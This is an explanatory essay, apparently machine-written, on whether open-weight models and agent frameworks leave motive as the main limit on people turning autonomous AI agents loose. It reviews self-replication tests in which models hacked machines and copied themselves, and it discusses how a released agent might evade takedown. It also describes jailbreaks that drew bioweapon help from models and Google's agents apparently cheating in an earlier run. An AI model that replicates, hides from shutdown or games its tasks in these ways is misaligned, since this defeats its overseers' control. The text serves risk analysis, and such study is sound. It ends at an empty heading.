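# Do cheap open-weight AI agents leave motive as the main limit on rogue releases?

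## What a rogue release is, and what it means for motive to be the limit

In a rogue release, someone leaves an autonomous AI agent running with no one controlling it, whether on purpose or through neglect. In the simplest case, someone downloads an AI model from a public website, connects it to free software that lets it run programs and browse the web, types in a goal and walks away. The agent might run on a spare computer or a rented server. It keeps working towards its goal until something stops it, such as an unpaid hosting bill.

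Until recently, a person who wanted to carry out a rogue release faced two early obstacles. The companies that trained capable models kept them and sold access through accounts they could monitor and close. Even with access, someone had to write the software that let a model act, and few people could. Downloadable models and ready-made agent software have lowered both obstacles. Proponents of the "democratization of destruction" argument conclude that motive will soon be the main limit. Critics answer that skill, running costs and defences still decide what happens. The two sides often talk past each other, partly because they count different events as rogue releases and partly because "the main limit" can mean two things.

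### Open weights, agent frameworks and release

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they determine how the model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new data). It avoids "open-source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Someone can run an agent without the withheld parts.

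A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also get past the built-in safeguards at little cost, either by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests so that the model doesn't refuse them. Licences don't help much. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

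Anyone who downloads a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it, which is most of the expense. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised computing chips) to train, but only a few to run. Most households don't own even a few data-centre chips, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. But smaller open-weight models need less, and they are improving quickly.

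On its own, a model only takes in text and produces text. An agent framework is software that lets it act in steps, with tools, memory and a schedule, without a person approving each step. The framework sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply may contain a command, such as one to open a web page or run a script. The framework carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for the next step. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenClaw as an example of a system that already works over long periods and pursues long-term objectives with minimal human intervention.

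People use the word "release" both for a company publishing a model's weights and for a person setting an agent loose. Publishing weights makes rogue releases possible, but a model could be downloaded a million times without one occurring. An escape, in which an agent copies itself out of a company's systems on its own initiative, is a third kind of event. Nobody chose to let the agent go, so a lack of human motive could not have prevented it. The question of motive applies to people who deliberately turn an agent loose and to people who start one for an ordinary reason and then stop watching it.

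People can release an agent without wishing anyone harm, so motive in this debate should cover any reason for a release, including curiosity, profit and protest as well as the wish to do harm. Qu and colleagues suggest that people might deploy a self-sustaining agent to earn money for its creators, or release one as an open-ended experiment.

### Attempts, running agents, survivors and harm

An attempt is any try at a rogue release, including one that fails because the model doesn't fit in the machine's memory or the agent keeps repeating a broken command. A running agent has got past this stage and is working on its goal, but it depends on its releaser's money, accounts or hardware. Qu and colleagues describe such agents as bound to a sponsor. These agents are easy to stop by shutting down the process or revoking the credentials.

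A viable release keeps itself running, or spreads, after its releaser stops paying for it and maintaining it. Qu and colleagues describe the stages leading to this. The agent first has to earn at least what it spends on computing, tools and fees, but a hosting company can still end it by switching off a single machine. Next it has to copy itself to new machines faster than anyone takes the copies down. At the last stage it can also rewrite its own tactics and code when platforms respond, and it no longer depends on what its developer wants.

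The usual measure of spread is the replication number, R, which is the average number of working copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If a copy lasts ten days on average and makes a new one every five, R is 2 and the population grows. If R stays below 1, the population dies out. Some agents would be weight-carrying replicators, which copy their model's parameters, or weights, to each new machine. They need no outside model provider, so no provider can stop them by closing an account, but they have to copy a lot of data. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte.

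An agent's ability to survive on its own is separate from its ability to cause serious harm. Barnett accepts that some agents able to copy themselves and adapt might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. An agent can also cause harm without a hostile person directing it or the ability to operate without its owner. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and found that most of those with real-world harm had no attacker. The agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Because these agents were doing assigned work, the finding doesn't show how often a rogue release would cause harm.

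People often mistake evidence about one of these outcomes for evidence about another. Download counts help show how many people could attempt a release, but they don't measure harm. A laboratory test in which an agent copies itself doesn't measure harm either, and it is only partial evidence about survival because nobody in the laboratory is trying to take the copies down.

### A simple model

A short formula keeps the outcomes apart:

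surviving releases = N × m × a × s

N is the number of people who might conceivably release a rogue agent, m is the share of them with a motive, a is the share of those motivated people who can get an agent running, and s is the share of releases that survive. N × m is then the number of willing people, N × m × a is the number of running agents if everyone willing and able goes ahead, and N × m × a × s is the number of viable releases. Serious harm would need a separate factor, which would apply to short-lived agents as well as to survivors.

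Risk analysts have multiplied similar factors before. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, multiplies the number of possible actors by their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of succeeding outside it and the probability that they have the goal at all. Two more factors cover whether an epidemic follows and how many people it kills. Without the details specific to biology, the calculation multiplies the number of people by their ability and their motive.

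The number of surviving releases is a product of several factors, so doubling the number of willing people doubles it, and so does doubling the share of them who are able. By this test, no factor limits releases more than any other, so anyone who calls motive the main limit must mean something else.

They might mean that motive is the rarest ingredient, the smallest number in the product. Or they might mean that motive is the binding constraint, the factor whose easing would most increase the number of releases, while easing the others would change little. The second term comes from economics, and Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) explain in *Growth Diagnostics* why the two readings can differ. They advise governments to start with the obstacle to economic growth whose removal would directly do the most good, which may not be the largest. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily,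 but if its firms have few projects worth investing in, scrapping the tax will hardly affect growth. In their framework, an obstacle stops binding once the distortion behind it is gone.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference for rogue releases. If N is one billion and one person in a million wants to release an agent to do harm, 1,000 people are willing. In the example, the share of them who are able rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and then to everyone. The second row of the table also counts curiosity as a motive, which raises the willing share to 1 person in 1,000.

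| Motives counted (invented figures) | Willing people | Running agents, a = 1 in 10,000 | Running agents, a = 1 in 10 | Running agents, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to do harm, 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Curiosity included, 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, motive is rarer than ability, at one in a million against one in ten thousand, so on the rarity reading motive was already the main limit. Yet better tools could make the most difference at that point, because they could still raise a ten-thousandfold. Once a reaches 1 in 10, they can raise it at most tenfold more, and at a = 1 they can't raise it at all. The claim that motive is the main limit therefore has to mean that a is close to 1, so that cheaper tools no longer make much difference. Whether a is that high is a question of fact, which can't be settled by showing that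 few people want to do harm.

The second row also suggests that motive may not be a reassuring limit. The ceiling is a thousand agents if only malice counts as a motive and a million if curiosity also counts, so two people can agree that motive is the only limit left and still disagree a thousandfold about the ceiling.

The table also counts running agents without showing how many survive. If s is zero, no agents survive in either row, however many people are willing and able to release them. Survival is then the binding constraint on viable releases, and more motive or skill would only produce more agents that stop running when their money runs out. If s is 1 in 100, the hundred running agents in the first row would leave one survivor on average.

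Ability breaks down into steps, such as choosing a model, finding hardware, configuring the framework and getting past the safeguards. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological attacks as a chain of steps, in which an actor must pass every step and stronger actors pass each one more often. They found that when the steps are unequally hard, success depends mostly on the hardest one. If the same holds for agents and finding hardware is the hardest step, making models even easier to download would barely increase an actor's ability to release one.

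They also found that as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the likely source of an event, because there are so many more of them. In an invented example, there are a thousand weak actors for every strong one, and a weak actor has a one in ten chance of passing each step, while a strong actor has a nine in ten chance. With ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about a third of the time and the thousand weak ones almost never do. With two steps, the strong actor succeeds about four times in five, and the weak ones together succeed ten times on average. Software that removes steps can therefore change who carries out releases as well as how many people do.

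### When the factors move together

Counterterrorism planners in the United States have long relied on a similar formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, identified weaknesses that can make it a poor guide to where to spend money. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three factors as a suitable way to break risk down, but wrote risk as a function of them without specifying how they combine.

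Simply multiplying the factors gives the wrong answer when they depend on one another. In the first row of the example, 1,000 people out of a billion are willing. If 1 person in 10,000 is able, the billion contains 100,000 able people. If willingness and ability are independent, the expected overlap is 0.1 of a person, or roughly a one-in-ten chance that anyone is both willing and able. But if all the willing people happened to be good programmers, the overlap would be 1,000, the most the example allows, before any tool got cheaper. If everyone with the skills had too much to lose, the overlap would be zero. Both m and the general level of skill are the same in all three cases, so a has to be the share of able people among the motivated, not among everybody.

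Righetti thinks that people who are more likely to succeed at bioterrorism are also more likely to try. Someone who expects a year of work for a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months of work for a 20% chance. He also estimates people's chance of succeeding outside the laboratory given that they have succeeded inside it, because those who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably unusually capable or persistent.

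If people weigh the effort before they start, some of what looks like a lack of motive is reluctance to go to the trouble. Someone who would never spend a month releasing an agent might spend an idle evening on it. Easier tools would then raise m as well as a, and would keep adding releases even after everyone with a strong motive was already able to carry one out. Motive is fully the limit only if m stays roughly the same as the work gets easier, and there is little reason to expect that when the motive is curiosity.

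The survival rate can fall as releases rise. The people whom easier tools bring in will mostly have less skill than those who managed without them, and their agents will presumably not last as long. Suppose, with invented figures again, that ten skilled people each release an agent and 1 in 10 survives, which makes one survivor on average. Better tools then bring in ninety novices, whose agents survive 1 time in 1,000. The number of running agents rises tenfold, but the average number of survivors rises only from 1 to 1.09, where the formula with a fixed s would have predicted 10. The novices' odds would improve if the software supplied the skill they lack, as people who think motive will soon be the only limit expect it to.

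## The view that only motive will be left

The argument that motive will become the main limit is older than AI agents, and its best-known versions concern bombs and pathogens. It holds that technology puts a means of destruction within almost everyone's reach, and that among so many people someone will always want to use it.

### Cheap means and the people who would use them

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, pointed out in *Why the future doesn't need us* that building a nuclear bomb took rare raw materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programmes. By contrast, he expected that small groups and even individuals could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics without big facilities or rare materials, because knowledge alone would be enough. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".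 He also worried that machines able to copy themselves could multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nobody has to mine or refine an idea, so once it is out, people can copy it freely and no one can take it back.

Joy said less about who would use such things, a question the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would then each have destroyed a city. Any one person is unlikely to want to, but among billions of people it is nearly certain that somebody will, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. Bostrom calls people who would act to destroy civilisation, even if it did them great harm, the "apocalyptic residual".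 He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and would ignore any threat of punishment. In a world of eight billion, that means over 8,000 people.

How much this matters depends on how much harm each of them could do. Bostrom counts a technology as a threat to civilisation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

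Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that motive could be the main limit on how many people release agents, yet reducing it could do little to prevent the worst outcomes. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause devastation, would cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude (factor of ten) as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That gap covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is a tenth of the range if the uncertainty spans three orders and a twentieth if it spans six. Halving the number of willing people would still halve the number of running agents.

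*Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the work of Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who thinks terrorism researchers have concentrated on how attackers misuse AI and neglected how AI itself might feed grievance. If he is right, AI could increase the number of people who are willing to do harm as well as the number who are able to.

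### Whether ability and motive exclude each other

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei applies Joy's argument to AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models. He agrees that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and adds that the two "may even be negatively correlated". He argues that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and that such a person rarely wants to kill large numbers of strangers. He fears that AI will break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist.

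Amodei claims that ability and motive are negatively correlated, so people with both are rare, and he names some who had both. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei is less careful a few paragraphs later, when he writes that AI will break the correlation as if he had already established that it exists.

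His conclusion doesn't depend on it, though. In the earlier example, with 1,000 willing people and ability independent of willingness, an expected 0.1 people were both willing and able. Suppose a negative correlation made that 0.01. A tool that made everyone able would produce 1,000 capable attackers either way, so the correlation would only change the increase from ten-thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold. A positive correlation would make the increase smaller, because more of the willing people would already have been able to act.

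Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to suggest that ability and the desire to kill are positively correlated. Amodei replies that the sample is biased. If an attack takes great ability, those who succeed will be very able, even if most people who want to kill are not. He points to school shootings, which take little skill and which less able people do commit. His reply is sound, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't confirm his own claim. A proper test would need to include people who wanted to attack but never managed to, and most of them leave no record. Righetti, by contrast, thinks people with better odds of success are more likely to try. Both effects could be real, since a scientist's good odds of success may encourage her even as her career holds her back.

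Some researchers on extremism reach Amodei's conclusion from the record of attacks. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, writes that capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, and that AI is narrowing the gap. Aum Shinrikyo had money and plenty of motive but still failed often. Klempner attributes this to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how needed to make a written procedure work. People can't learn from a manual why their own attempt went wrong, but they may be able to learn it from a model. He also cites a study of lone actors between 1990 and 2012 in which more than half were socially isolated, and he suggests that a model can stand in for the partner or mentor they lacked.

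Klempner says that each time the effort of a plot doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. By this rule, a tool that cut the work to a tenth would leave ten times as many people seeing it through, so AI could increase the number of attacks without changing anyone's wishes. But if halving the effort always doubles the number of attackers, effort never stops being a limit, which conflicts with the claim that only motive will be left. Because the number of willing people is finite, the number of attackers must level off at some point, beyond which motive is the only limit. Nobody has shown where that point lies for releasing an agent.

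Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that people who could do harm with AI may not choose to. Disturbed people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, and a germ might infect whoever releases it and would be hard to aim at particular victims. He also notes that killers follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though he sees no new technology behind the change. He concludes that this reluctance is flimsy protection, since motives can shift for any reason or none, and a rare motive has to appear only once. Even so, he would bet against anyone carrying out a biological attack as soon as it became widely possible.

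Bostrom, too, thinks a destructive act becomes more likely once a first case has made it a familiar option. If people mostly copy what others have done, malicious agent releases might stay rare for years after they became easy and then arrive in a cluster. A quiet period would then be weak evidence that few people are willing to release such agents.

### The argument applied to agents

Joy and Bostrom were not writing about open-weight agents, and Amodei's discussion of destruction begins with rented AI systems. Applied to rogue releases, their argument depends on four claims: nobody can recall published weights, the model contains the expert skill, a release needs no laboratory or special materials, and the releaser does not have to stay involved.

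Joy's warning fits agents better than it fits most weapons because released weights cannot be recalled. Every nuclear bomb uses up plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, while one downloaded file can supply any number of releases. But the danger may not be permanent. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes once protective technology makes the harm affordable to stop. Weights stay the same unless someone trains them further, and defenders will have newer models. So being unable to recall weights matters most if developers publish each generation before defenders have adapted to the last.

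The claim about packaged skill is also stronger for agents. In Amodei's biological scenario, a model guides an inexperienced person through weeks or months of work, but the person still has to do the work by hand. An agent framework passes the model's commands straight to a computer, so the releaser's own lack of skill matters much less. Downloadable models may not have enough skill themselves. Klempner says that open models lag behind the best closed ones, most of all on the hardest technical tasks. Researchers can measure how large the gap is on the tasks a released agent faces. Keeping an agent running while people try to shut it down may also take far more skill than starting it.

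A release does need less equipment than any of Joy's technologies. In biology, suppliers could still stop an attacker, because companies make genetic material to order and could check what customers ask for, though they often don't. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. No equivalent supplier could stop someone from running a small model on a home computer. Bostrom says that controlling materials fails when the economy needs them everywhere, as it does glass and metal, and the same is true of ordinary computers. The chips that run the largest models are scarcer, and people usually rent them from companies that can see who their customers are. The comparison with germs also overstates an agent's independence, because an agent still needs a computer after its release, whereas a contagious germ lives off the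 people it infects.

A release differs most from an ordinary attack in that the releaser can walk away. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI, together with better robotics and sensors, to help ever-smaller groups use targeted violence from a distance. In that scenario, someone still chooses the target. After a rogue release, nobody directs the agent, which removes several of the things that Amodei thinks might deter attackers, such as the risk of infection and the need for months of patience.

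A rogue release also takes away the attacker's control over who gets hurt, which many attackers want. A person with a particular enemy has good reason to keep steering the agent. Most people with a definite hostile purpose may therefore prefer to misuse an agent they control. A rogue release suits people who don't mind what happens. Among malicious people they are a smaller group, which includes Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. A rogue release also suits people with no hostile purpose, such as the curious and those hoping for a profit, but the argument about destruction is not about how many of them there are.

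The analogy is weakest on the scale of the harm. Joy wrote that uncontrolled copying in computer networks could be a nuisance and at worst would disable a machine or bring down a network. He reserved his alarm for things that copy themselves in the physical world. A quarter of a century later, Amodei expects AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat, but he thinks they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and he is more hopeful about defending against them. Agents could also do harm beyond attacking computers. Amodei mentions that AI systems could manipulate or pay people to act for them. But the argument from cheap destruction relies on one success being enough, and nobody has shown that releasing a single agent would be enough. If each release does only modest damage, it would take a very large number of them to meet Bostrom's test.

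### Whether the model's refusals are the real gate

Some counterterrorism specialists share the worry about cheap destruction but disagree about what stands in the way. They hold that a model's capability sets the most help it could give, and that whether it complies with harmful requests or refuses them determines how much of that help a user gets. On this view, a motivated person still can't get help from a model that refuses, and the model's response to harmful requests is the critical variable, which developers can test and improve between versions.

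Tests at Alice, the AI safety company where Klempner works, show why this seems plausible. In February 2026, its researchers posed as lone individuals with harmful intentions and talked to several leading models, using ordinary conversation and persuasion without technical tricks. Experts with doctorates judged whether the answers were dangerous and usable. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with every stage from obtaining dangerous biological material to using it. Klempner thinks a series of requests that each looked reasonable gradually weakened the safeguards. He reports selected failures but no overall failure rate, so it is unclear how often they happen, and nobody tried to carry out the advice.

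The developer of a closed model can keep working on the problem. Anthropic runs a separate filter that blocks output related to biological weapons, and Amodei puts its cost at close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. The filter works because whoever operates the servers wants it there. Users can remove the refusals from open-weight models and share the altered copies. Once one person has done that for a given model, the developer's choices about what the model will refuse no longer protect against people who get the altered copy.

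Klempner still expects the extra trouble to give some protection. By his rule, if switching to an open model and getting round its safeguards doubles the effort of an attack, half of the would-be attackers give up. That seems right for the first person to get round the safeguards, but much less so for the thousandth, who only has to find the resulting file. For open weights, the reading that puts willingness first therefore becomes mostly the same as the one that puts motive first, except before publication, when a developer can still decide whether to publish.

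A model's willingness to comply also matters less for rogue releases than for weapons advice, because many releases involve no request that a model would refuse. A model with its refusals intact would probably start work if told to "earn enough to pay for your server and keep going", though it might decline later steps such as stealing a password. Its refusals would then reduce the harm an agent does without much reducing the number of people who release one.

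### What the view recommends

If motive is the last limit, governments can either keep the means from spreading or act on the people who might use them. Joy wanted the world to give up research into the most dangerous technologies. Amodei admires Joy's essay but rejects giving up whole fields. He proposes that AI companies put safeguards on their own models, and that laws begin with transparency and add stricter, narrower rules once the evidence of danger is clearer. People who worry specifically about open weights favour limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models.

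Such limits can buy time. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best because other people will rediscover the information, and another AI developer may similarly publish a comparable model a year later. But he thinks even a little time can be worth having if defences arrive first. It is also practical to check the people who hold a dangerous technology while there are few of them. His example is screening applicants to the biology laboratories where a new technique first appears. For an AI model, the equivalent group is the company's own staff until it publishes the weights, after which anyone can obtain them.

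Deterrence works on people who weigh the consequences. Klempner thinks that even a loose suspicion of being identifiable is often enough to disrupt a plot, and he suggests giving advanced capabilities only to users who have verified their identity. Identity checks can't stop someone running a model already on their own computer. Bostrom argues more broadly that if a technology is destructive enough, deterrence fails even when the police are certain to catch every perpetrator, because the apocalyptic residual doesn't care about being caught. Even if the threat of prison stopped 99 per cent of a million people willing to release an agent, 10,000 would go ahead.

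Finding dangerous people early has a similar problem of scale. Suppose a population of a billion includes 1,000 malicious people, and a screening method judges 99 per cent of people correctly, which is a generous assumption. It would find 990 of the 1,000 but also flag about ten million people who meant no harm, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a real threat. In a laboratory with 1,000 staff, the same method would wrongly flag about ten people, few enough to interview them all. There may also be less time to find dangerous people. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, reports that the time between radicalisation and action has shortened over the past twenty-five years and that AI could shorten it further.

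Better surveillance could improve these odds. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington institute CSIS, AI will strengthen state counterterrorism as well as extremists, often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties. Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a device that sends video and sound to the authorities for AI to check. He sets out what such monitoring could achieve and largely leaves the case against it to others. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Even the monitoring Bostrom describes might struggle with rogue releases. He says that whether the authorities can intercept an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from legal behaviour. Someone with a suitable model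 can prepare a release in an evening on a private computer, and most of what they do looks like ordinary use of agent software.

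## The view that skill and upkeep still set the limit

Sceptics can accept that someone could prepare a rogue release in an evening, but they doubt that the agent would last through the following weeks, because starting an agent is much easier than keeping one running while other people try to get rid of it. In terms of the earlier formula, they expect s, the share of releases that survive, to stay near zero however many people want to release an agent. Some also doubt that people with little skill can get much out of a capable model, which would keep a, the share of motivated people who are able, below 1.

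### An agent with nobody to look after it

Software that runs for months usually has people maintaining it, who deal with expired passwords, full disks, changes to website layouts and hosting companies that ask for proof of identity. A released agent has to handle these problems alone. If its work annoys anyone, it also has to hide and replace any accounts and machines it loses. A criminal running a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) can rent another server when the police seize the first, but someone who has walked away from an agent can't do that, and may never learn that it has stopped.

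Small daily risks soon add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 5 per cent chance each day of hitting a problem it can't fix. It would last twenty days on average and have less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting two months. Copying itself would help, but only if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it fails, is at least 1. Copies also share weaknesses. If they all break into machines through the same software flaw, one widely installed fix would stop them all from spreading.

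Even in successful long runs, agents get a lot of support. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, examined the claim with three colleagues. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had built software to kill and restart stuck agents. After the agents seemed to cheat in an earlier run, its engineers added safeguards and ran the task again. Google did not say clearly whether the final run needed manual restarts, approvals or fixes.

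Some of that support could be released with the agent, since a restart script is only more software. The releaser can't include a person who notices that the agent is doing the wrong thing and changes the setup. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that Google's experiment adds to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But nobody was trying to stop Google's agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about hosting, accounts or concealment, where a released agent has opponents.

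### What security experts said about the replication tests

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a test in which models broke into a series of machines and copied themselves onto them. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Outside security experts were less alarmed.

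Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". According to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws the models exploited, and thought the results might look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He did think it was probably the first time a model had shown it could exploit flaws to copy itself to a new server. He also objected that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be easy to notice. The transfer takes about 13 minutes at a gigabit per second, and about 11 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

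Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, made a similar point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He saw a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks rather than a new form of machine life. He said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from public release, could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power. Watkins worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine).

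The criticism that the flaws were planted matters most when the target is a well-run company, but many real targets are poorly defended. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five cyber incidents last year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability. Many mid-sized firms lack the money or staff to keep up. Home devices are often even less secure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak.

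The objection about noise is weaker than it sounds, because a hijacked machine could download the weights from a public website, which might look like a developer downloading a model to anyone watching the network. The sceptics have a stronger argument, better than the one about planted flaws, that the machine still has to run the model. The easiest targets, such as cheap television boxes, are also the weakest computers. In tests that Anthropic reported in October 2026, only a very large open-weight model could manage the copying, and it ran on a separate server because the target machines couldn't hold it. Anthropic also did not test real security controls. For now, a capable replicator that carries its own weights needs machines that are both poorly defended and powerful, and owners of expensive hardware have more reason to watch it. None of the critics estimated how many such machines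 exist, so their argument shows that spreading is harder than the laboratory results suggest, but not that R must stay below 1.

### What open weights add to existing tools

Sceptics also argue that some of the damage a released agent could do would happen anyway. Hackers were writing worms long before language models existed, so it is misleading to attribute all of it to open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the relevant quantity marginal risk, meaning the extra risk to society compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search.

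Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that already exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to that risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond to the increase, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded that those six were insufficient evidence of added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

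In one worked example, they judged the added risk low for tools that automatically find software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had free tools for the job and defenders could run the same tools with better access to their own systems. In the other, they judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Once somebody has adapted a model for the purpose, people without expertise can use it easily, and it may run on a phone or laptop, where no company can block it.

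As with finding vulnerabilities, defenders against a rogue release can use the same models, and the threat has an older counterpart that needs no AI. According to Tom's Hardware, a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, while a replicator driven by a model might take days to set itself up on one. But the model-driven replicator can work out how to deal with a machine its author never planned for. And as with fake images, a novice can use a model that somebody else has adapted and that no provider can control. The risk added by AI is therefore smaller than the total risk, but not negligible.

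Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about vulnerabilities also depends on the assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Their framework deals with intentional misuse of known kinds, so a release by someone who is merely curious fits it poorly. They left out AI takeover scenarios.

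### Slow adoption, and why attackers may escape it

Sceptics often add that new capabilities take a long time to have effects. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a paper with Kapoor, divides the process into four stages: a new method, products built on it, early adoption, and adaptation to it. He sees limits on speed at every stage and a big gap between models and products. A high test score shows that a model can do something, but not that a product built on it will be reliable or useful.

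Kapoor and Narayanan don't apply this directly to rogue releases. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they separate their argument about jobs, which rests on slow adoption, from their argument about misuse, which rests on the balance between attackers and defenders. Neither an attacker nor a person releasing an agent has to reorganise a company before causing harm.

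The difference between being able to do something and doing it reliably does carry over. A worker who uses an unreliable tool can check the output and try again, but an unsupervised agent has to catch its own errors, and a single mistake, such as deleting the file that holds its login details, can end the run.

### A trial of access against success

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how much access to language models helps untrained people succeed at laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and leading language models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the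 internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five people with the internet only (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Participants often failed to get accurate answers from the models, which frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. A novice may lack the knowledge to spot such errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes for a comparison. Both the language-model group and the internet-only group rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

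The models may still have helped a little. People who had them were more likely to get through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence.

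The result is poor evidence about agents because the uncertainty is wide, the models are old, and the participants had to do the work by hand, which someone releasing an agent does not. The trial also doesn't measure the most that a skilled user could get from a model, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The more useful lesson is that experts who knew how well models scored on biology tests still expected much more success than the trial produced. People who predict the behaviour of released agents from laboratory scores could make the same mistake.

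### How far the reply reaches

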